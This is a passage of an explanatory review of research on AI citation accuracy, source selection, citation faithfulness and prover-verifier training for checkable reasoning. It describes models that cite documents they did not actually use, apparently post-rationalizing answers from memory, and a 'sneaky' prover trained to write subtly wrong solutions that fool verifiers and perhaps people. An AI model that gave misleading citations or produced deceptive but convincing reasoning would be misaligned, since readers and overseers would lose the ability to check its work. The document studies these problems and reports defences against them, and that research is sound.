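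The judge may also have been too strict. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it. If the judge made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4-mini in Leung and colleagues' test of verifiers, Claude Opus 4.5's true share of supported citations would be about 92% instead of 77%. GPT-5.4's would hardly change, at about 50%, and OSS-120B's would fall to about 15%, so the gap between models would remain wide.

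The sample also seems smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes. The share of questions on which a model produced a properly cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth for all 14 models (83.3%, 96.7% and so on), which is consistent with 30 questions but not 130. Pixtral Large's 16.7% would then mean five reports, too few to judge its citations by.

### What other audits found

The other audits also found that many working citations lack full support, but they count different things. In *OpenBioRQ*, about 56% of the real citations had full support, near the middle of PwC's range. *Verifiable by Construction* reports that in SourceCheckup, half or more of a model's medical responses were not fully supported. A system with that result could be much better than one with 56% of its citations fully supported, because a single unsupported statement keeps a whole response from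 counting as fully supported. For example, if each of ten statements independently has a 93% chance of being supported, all ten are supported only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists judge how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, major inaccuracies in 20%, and at least one significant problem in 45%.

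Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of sourcing problems. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. These problems include missing and misleading attributions, not only claims that the cited source doesn't support. The judges worked for news organisations, which have a stake in how assistants credit them, but that can't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the others.

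These products had been improving. In the BBC's February 2025 study, 51% of their answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in a later study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

More recent tests of news answers have produced conflicting results. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study in which Forum AI, a startup, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, judging answers by how strong their citations look would mislead readers, but the startup used its own AI model to grade the answers.

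The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy. A reader who knows these outlets could recognize them from the name alone.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. NPR tested whether the answers were right, but not whether the citations supported them.

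### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues tested whether an agent that searches longer cites more accurately. They limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are actions such as running a search. The table shows the share of citations that were supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
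| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers attribute the fall in support to information overload, in which a model that has gathered many pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

More than half of GPT-5.4's drop in citation accuracy came between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest came between 100 and 150, which doesn't fit well with the model becoming steadily more overloaded. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more gradually and changed little after 50 calls. Agents that search more may also write longer reports with more specific statements, which are harder to support in full. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from overload.

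The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls matches 11 supported citations out of 14, and Claude Opus 4.6's 61.2% at 50 calls matches 30 out of 49, though larger samples could produce the same figures. If those are the real counts, the 78.6% could be off by more than 20 points either way. The decline is fairly convincing because it appears in both models and across seven limits, but its size is much less certain.

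The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with their combined reward learned both to search more and to document its answers better, so more searching does not necessarily weaken the evidence.

### Exact quotations from newer models

*Verifiable by Construction* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from the second half of 2026. The researchers gave 14 models relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that a language model had written from those guidelines. The models had to give a word-for-word quotation for each claim in their answers. The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations.

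The second column of the table gives the share of claims with at least one exact quotation, allowing for small differences in formatting. The third gives the share of claims that such quotations fully supported. For the last column, a language model searched the sections that the answering model had read, looking for evidence missing from the quotations.

| Model | Exact quotation | Full support from quotations | Full support after search |
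|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models could copy quotations accurately without the special software that GopherCite needed. Claude Opus 5 copied almost perfectly, but its quotations often supported only part of what it claimed. For example, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation included the dose and the benefit but not the 12-week starting point.

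Additions like this made up 347 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. In another 40 cases, it overstated the strength of a recommendation. Claims rarely contradicted their quotations outright, whichever model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.4 at every sentence length, and it also wrote more long sentences, which gave each quotation more to support.

As the last column shows, most of the missing evidence was in the material that the models had read. Claude Opus 5's main weakness was therefore that its quotations didn't cover the whole claim. It seldom made claims without a basis in the guidelines. Most models improved when the researchers explicitly told them to quote support for every point, though a gap remained. The researchers describe the set-up as close to a best case, because the guidelines were certain to contain the answers.

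GPT-5 mini came first in this test but had the lowest support of the 11 proprietary models in PwC's. Claude Haiku 4.5 came second in PwC's test and near the bottom in this one. One test rewards choosing and copying a sufficient passage from supplied material, and the other rewards finding a web page that contains the claim, so neither gives a general ranking of how well models cite.

The two tests also differ in how much a reader must read to check a claim. In PwC's test, she would have to search a whole page to discover that the claim was missing. When a quotation appears beside the claim, a reader who compares the two can see that the quotation doesn't mention 12 weeks. Overstatement is harder to catch, because a lay reader may not know that guidelines use "should" and "may" for recommendations of different strength.

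## What a supporting source leaves unproved

A source can fully support a claim that is false or one-sided. Nor does support show why the model made the claim.

### Sources that state myths and fictions

In 2022, Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged the same answers in two evaluations. In one, they saw each answer with its quotation and decided whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without its quotation, next to correct and incorrect answers from the benchmark, and decided whether it was literally true and whether it was informative.

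| System | Plausible and supported | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite (fine-tuned, best of 16) | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% |
| Gopher, without quotations | not rated | 31.0% | 82.2% |

At least about 37% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported but not true, and the share is higher if any true answers lacked support. Gopher's higher score for truth probably comes from vaguer answers, since a reply that makes no definite claim can count as true. Quoting sources made almost no difference to the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

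When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a fireman whose job is to burn such houses. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions about fiction and advertising might have changed some of their ratings.

The novel *Fahrenheit 451* supports the false answer that firemen burn houses with controversial books in them, but hardly anyone would publish a page explaining that they don't. Clearer instructions would therefore not give the model anything better to quote. GopherCite did better where somebody had debunked the myth. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article rejecting the 10% myth.

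Restricting a model to trusted sources would remove some of these errors, but Menick and colleagues point out that no approved list would cover every claim and that even Wikipedia contains mistakes. Newer systems with access to the whole web resist many falsehoods, as NPR found when it tested chatbots on foreign propaganda.

### How models choose between sources

Selective evidence is harder to notice than fabricated evidence because the quoted source can be real and accurate. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that several later studies failed to replicate. A reader who sees only the original study has no reason to doubt it, so she depends on the model's choice of sources.

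Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined this choice in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected real web passages arguing for yes or no, then gave a model one passage from each side and had it answer using only those two. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. They tested every pair in both orders because the order can affect a model's answer.

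Wan and colleagues edited passages to test what made them convincing to language models. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a more objective tone made it no more convincing than adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, and sometimes less. Opening a passage with a sentence saying it was about the question made it considerably more convincing, although this added no evidence. Wan and colleagues concluded that the models relied too heavily on relevance and largely ignored signs of quality that people care about.

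Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several years old. They also received the passages without web addresses or dates, so they could not take the publisher into account.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming the source. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or product, so the models could not answer from memory. They measured how the probability of choosing table A changed when they named a source for each table:

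source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives A a 50% chance without sources and a 65% chance when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations.

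Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this ranking, which otherwise seems sensible. This is a serious weakness on the web, where many sites copy the same article. A model might choose the Task Force's current page over one health blog, but choose the 2016 advice on aspirin if five blogs repeat it. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

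Most of the models also tended to pick a side when the two tables named no sources and so gave no way to settle the disagreement. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, Qwen2.5-7B gave it an average probability of 2%. The highest figure among the models was 59%, for Qwen2.5-32B. A model's confidence may not warn the reader either, since *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models failed to lower their confidence appropriately when their evidence was unreliable.

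Models can cite a narrow range of evidence even when they don't have to settle a disagreement. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from three companies to choose up to ten papers from random sets of 30. The models saw real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, altered years and no journal names. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the models' citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance.

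Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as much as models from the same company did, so a reader who asks a second chatbot for other sources may get much the same selection. The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so the favoured papers may have been better.

### Showing the reader that sources disagree

The usual measures of support cannot detect this problem, because they count a claim as supported if any source backs it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with every retrieved document separately. If D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it, then

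contradiction ratio = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

The two reported measures are the average ratio across an answer's claims and the share of claims that have documents on both sides. Lower values are better for both.

Suppose a model retrieves the Task Force's 2016 and 2022 statements and an old magazine article, and makes two claims. The first is that people in their sixties at raised risk of heart disease can reasonably start taking aspirin, which the 2016 statement and the article support and the 2022 statement contradicts. The second is that aspirin can cause bleeding, which all three sources support. The contradiction ratios are 1/3 and 0, which average 1/6, and half of the claims conflict with a source. An ordinary support score would still be perfect, because each claim has at least one supporting source.

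A model can improve its score by acknowledging the disagreement. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support. If the first claim mentioned both the old advice and the new, all three documents would support it and the conflict would disappear.

In a test on 2,293 examples using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified 90% of the conflicts and 98% of the cases without one. The researchers then gave three models 100 questions with conflicting sources, and about half of the claims in the answers were in conflict. Asking for balance barely helped. With the most strongly worded request, the share of claims in conflict fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini but rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

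These figures may make the answers look less balanced than they were. If an answer presents each side's case in turn, software may split it into separate claims, each contradicted by the other side's documents. The score also gives every document the same weight, so in the aspirin example, two outdated pages count for more than the current advice. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that showing a model these conflicts made its answers to TruthfulQA more truthful.

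A good answer can take a side when sources conflict. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) distinguishes answers that silently choose one of two contradictory documents from answers that choose one but disclose the contradiction. The answer to the aspirin question should do the latter by following the 2022 advice and mentioning that older pages recommend something else.

Several newer systems try to handle disagreement before the model writes its answer:

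- **Weighing credibility.** *ConflictRAG* (2026) detects contradictions and scores the sources. One of its examples is a search that returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 units of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800. Its scoring method did 7.1% better than hand-written rules.
- **Settling the conflict.** *ArbGraph* (2026) compares competing pieces of evidence and resolves their conflicts first, so that the outcome depends less on how the model happens to write the text.
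- **Keeping the uncertainty.** Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, convert unresolved disagreement between passages into a measure of uncertainty instead of averaging it away.

If a system weighs conflicting evidence badly and its answer leaves out the evidence it decided against, a non-expert can't discover the mistake from the answer. Stating the uncertainty would at least let her know that she may need to look further.

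Automatic judges could also look for selective evidence directly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) instructs a judge to label a claim "conflicting" if it is literally true but leaves out context that would change a reader's impression. For example, saying that aspirin reduces the risk of heart attacks without mentioning that it raises the risk of bleeding would qualify. However, the paper reports that language models underuse verdicts of this kind.

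All these methods can compare only the documents they receive. A model that searched only for pages in favour of aspirin would have no conflict to report. The search also has to cover evidence on the other side, and Menick and colleagues suggest giving that job to a second, opposing model.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

A model may also settle on an answer and then look for a source that agrees with it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

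- the document is one of those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

If a model answers from memory and then picks a page that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader can't tell this from a faithful citation, so researchers have to change the documents and see how the model responds.

### Moving the words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone did not justify citing the altered document.

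Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it before for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They subtracted the share of cases in which the model would have cited the document anyway:

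effect = P(cites document with added words) − P(cites document without them)

The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers chose these documents because the model had cited them, so the citation rate was 100% even without the added words. Counting citations alone therefore can't show whether the added words had any effect, and Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure may have the same flaw.

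With relevant documents that the model had not cited, the citation followed the added words for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control is zero for these documents, so it can't explain why the rates are so far below 57%. The studies used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whether or not the new answer repeated the phrase.

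In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited the cartoon page as a clumsy way of following its instructions to use only the passages, since that page now contained part of the answer. The test also doesn't show that the original answer came from memory. It does show that matching words can determine where a citation goes, so a citation can't be assumed to record what the model used.

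Training that mainly rewarded correct answers did not solve the problem in three search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them about three percentage points more often on one set of questions. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven points. But Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, so the agents may behave differently when they run their own searches.

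### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether an answer came from the documents:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false number throughout the passages.
3. Ask the question again.

If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, the researchers conclude that it answered from memory. An early version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" could still contain the true year. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates of answering from memory.

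After the correction, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

The results also depended on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
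|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may well read a passage and reject its date as absurd, as a sensible person would. The test would count this as answering from memory, so the smallest changes to the date probably give the fairest estimate. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date but also stated the date it remembered and said the source seemed wrong, which is about as much as a non-expert could ask for.

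Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic verifier could not tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They argue that no check of support could tell the difference, because a model answering from memory will choose a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, where the remembered fact usually matches the source. But in this experiment the researchers had removed the remembered number from the passages, so a good verifier should have noticed the mismatch. The failure is therefore stronger evidence that this verifier was weak than that checking support is limited.

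The method that best identified claims from memory compared the model's predictions with and without the passages. It was too unreliable to use for warnings, because more than half of the claims it flagged came from the passages. The method mainly detected whether the model already knew the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

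### Removing the evidence

Researchers can also hide the cited material and measure how much the answer changes. *OmniTrace* (2026) compared the parts of a document that Qwen2.5-Omni cited with the same number of parts picked by OmniTrace, a method for tracing an answer to its sources. Hiding the parts OmniTrace picked had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the parts the model cited. For audio the ratio was 3.1, and 32 of the 120 responses that cited a time span had copied the example from the instructions. But for video, hiding either set had about the same effect on Qwen2.5-Omni.

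Hiding a page may not reveal that the model used it. If two pages report the Task Force's advice, hiding one may leave the answer unchanged because the other is still there. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead changes the activity of individual components inside the model to see which ones produce citations. The researchers used this method to induce citations and suppress spurious ones, which improved citation accuracy.

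### When the model's reasons matter

Abbas and colleagues distinguish corroborative citations, which support a claim, from contributive ones, which led the model to make it. They argue that a passage that merely agrees with a claim cannot confirm it. This seems too strong. If the Task Force advises a woman of 67 against starting aspirin, its advice is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards.

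A source found after the model has chosen its answer is weak evidence if the model would have found one for almost any answer. If it can find a supporting page for 95% of true answers and 60% of false ones, finding a page multiplies the odds that the answer is true by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. This raises a 50% chance of being true to only 61%. If the page has to come from a body that backs 90% of true answers and 5% of false ones, the odds increase 18-fold and the chance rises from 50% to 95%. For a single claim, knowing how reliable and representative the source is therefore helps the reader more than knowing when the model found it.

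Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where readers may struggle to judge whether a complex document supports the answer. Readers who can't check this have to trust that the model used the document properly, and that trust is misplaced if the citation is unfaithful.

Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the Task Force changed its advice, a model that relied on the page would change its answer, while one that relied on memory might repeat the old advice and cite the new page. A hospital choosing a system for thousands of patients would need to know which to expect, but could not find out by checking that today's citations are correct. Tests by Abbas and colleagues suggest that small open models usually follow the page, but the tests included no leading commercial models.

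In 2026, researchers could not treat a model's written reasoning as a dependable record of its reasons for an answer. Khan and Bhuyan cite VERITAS, a 2025 study in which two search agents' reasoning did not always match their searches, the information they found or the answers they gave.

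## Training models to write reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

Suppose people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today. No web page gives the total, so a model has to work it out, and a reader who wants to check the answer has to follow the steps: 3 × 42 = 126, and 42 + 126 = 168. A solution is checkable if a weaker checker can tell from it whether the answer is right. When the checker is a person, checkability is also called legibility.

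Training a model to get more answers right can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

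Kirchner and colleagues' remedy leaves faithfulness aside. They want a reader to be able to verify the solution, however the model arrived at it.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

The remedy builds on Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Their game has two players, a powerful prover that nobody trusts and a weak verifier that people do trust. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover always argues for yes, so it helps the verifier when the answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the answer is no. The researchers wanted the verifier to end up with two properties:

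- **Completeness:** if the answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier that it is yes.

The result depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn any difference between the messages it gets in true cases and in false ones, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits to a rule before anyone knows which question will come up, the prover does best by giving a real proof wherever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that this second version of the game is at equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its strategy, exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound. Their proof assumes that the verifier can follow such a rule.

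The researchers tested the game on small images that each contained a blue or red plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of an image, and the prover, which always argued for blue, told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover. Every image that the verifier accepted still had a blue plus. They also trained another verifier with a prover that only helped. A prover later trained to deceive this verifier could get it to accept every image with a red plus.

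The simplest kind of verifier in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) can check new reasoning of the sort it was trained on, but it may fail on reasoning that someone has edited in response to its verdicts. A verifier therefore needs to be trained against a prover that tries to fool it.

### Checkability training, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions. They used GSM, a public set of grade-school word problems, and added about 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The two models never trained on the same problems.

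One large model plays two provers, and its prompt tells it whether to be "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round has two phases, and both models start each round from their original state:

1. **Verifier training.** The small model learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
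2. **Prover training.** The large model writes solutions and learns by reinforcement. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.

The sneaky prover's tricks become training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions, in the same way that a reward model learns from pairs of answers, except that the label depends on which solution is correct and not on which one a person prefers. For the prover's reward, let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is

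- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below.

Correct solutions suit the helpful role, and wrong ones suit the sneaky role. Here is what each prover would earn for the same four solutions:

| Solution | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| B, wrong | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
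| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses more for C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. This breaks a condition of Kirchner and colleagues' own theorem about the game, which requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't.

They kept this reward because it worked better in practice. An alternative that met the condition gave a fixed −2 to every solution that didn't suit the role. Under that alternative, the two provers soon wrote in recognisably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to tell the styles apart instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward they kept, a very small model could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last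 round.

The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle. One of its early solutions, to a problem about a man selling lemonade, rambled about the man's relatives and fate. In round 3, it worked out what two flatmates should each pay for paint. They had 1,150 square feet to cover, and a gallon cost $50 and covered 400 square feet. The solution was orderly, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three and should each pay $100 instead of $75.

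The verifiers also became harder to fool. To test them, the researchers trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, and counted the training steps each needed to find a weakness. The number generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for the full 8,000 steps the researchers ran. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

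### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, about half of which were correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as before training, and it solved many more problems. OpenAI reports that this training raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone.

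One of OpenAI's examples shows the change in style. In the problem, Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old. The model originally wrote that Shawna was 3² = 9. This is correct only because Aliya's age happens to equal the multiplier, so a reader might wonder where the square came from. After five rounds of training, the model first stated that Shawna was three times as old as Aliya and then wrote 3 × 3 = 9.

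These results show that people got better at telling the helpful prover's correct solutions from its honest mistakes, but there is much less evidence about deliberate deception. Only ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions, in a pilot study with a one-minute limit. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, training against a small verifier also produces a model better at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a model to train others to find errors.

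The comparison with correctness training may also overstate the new method's advantage. The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its reasoning was more legible. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### The accuracy cost and the decoupled game

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost when a model is trained for checkability. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts OpenAI's figures at about 60% accuracy with checkability training and 80% with training for correctness alone. If checkability training achieved half the gain of correctness training, the model must have started at around 40%.

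Part of the loss in accuracy may arise because the same text has to serve as both the model's rough work and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing these jobs between two models, and Kim and Lee tried it. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's rough work as a solution that was easy to check. A "sneaky" translator was given the correct answer and wrote solutions supporting a different one, and a small verifier learned to judge the solutions from both translators.

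Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This requirement is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translator can keep the answer but invent new steps to reach it.

Their theorem covers the version of the game in which the verifier commits first. It states that the game is at equilibrium exactly when all of the following hold:

- the translator always keeps the solver's answer
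- the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is correct
- the verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

The solver can still make mistakes, in which case the verifier rejects the translation. But the proof requires a verifier that classifies every solution perfectly. Such a verifier could find the answer on its own by testing candidates, so we learn little from the theorem about how close a weak verifier can get.

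In the experiment, the solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator unsurprisingly kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, since its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which it followed 99.8% of the time. The results may also understate how well the ordinary game can work. It kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment, and Kim and Lee note that their single prover could not reason privately before writing its proof.

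Whether the translations were easier to check matters more, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They present the library problem as an example of solutions becoming shorter and clearer. By round 8, the faithful translator wrote that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. A reader has to do the addition herself to tell which answer is right. This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter solution isn't always more legible.

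The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total. To discourage it from making these convincing, Kim and Lee penalized it during training for high verifier scores on wrong answers instead of rewarding it.

Models trained to reason at length before they answer show a similar but weaker tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They showed small models the opening part of each piece and measured how often the small models could then finish the problem, which they call transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, had the second-lowest transfer utility. Across all 12, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the more accurate models, had the highest transfer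 utility, so an accurate model can still produce reasoning that a weaker model can use.

### Justifications in professional formats

Lawyers, too, separate finding an answer from defending it. A common template for legal writing states the conclusion, sets out and explains the rule, applies it to the facts and then repeats the conclusion. The US military has a similar convention called "bottom line up front". In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to follow these conventions, without any training.

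The fullest version of the aspirin answer quotes the Task Force's advice and explains why it applies to the woman. That version would fit this pattern if it began and ended with "No".

Qian and colleagues tested four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. The models answered 83.9% of the questions correctly with the professional format, 78.6% when told to think step by step before answering, and 80.9% when they gave only an answer. On one legal task, about hearsay, they answered only 54.5% correctly with the professional format.

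The researchers also scored the justifications on six features of their form, such as whether the answer appeared near the beginning and end, and whether the text used phrases like "based on". All six correlated with correct answers, but at least part of the correlation may come from how the scoring software found answers in the text. When the researchers removed the instructions about stating the conclusion clearly, accuracy on the financial questions fell to 35.1%, although the same models got 94.3% right when they gave only an answer. Accuracy so far below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that the software often failed to find the answer. The professional format may therefore have scored higher partly because its answers were easier to extract.

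The scores also don't measure whether a justification is sound. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a response with factual errors can score well, and they warn that structured justifications may make wrong answers more convincing. They also claim that the format makes errors easier for reviewers to find. They tested neither claim on people. Both could be true, for example if the format helps careful readers and misleads hurried ones.

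### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

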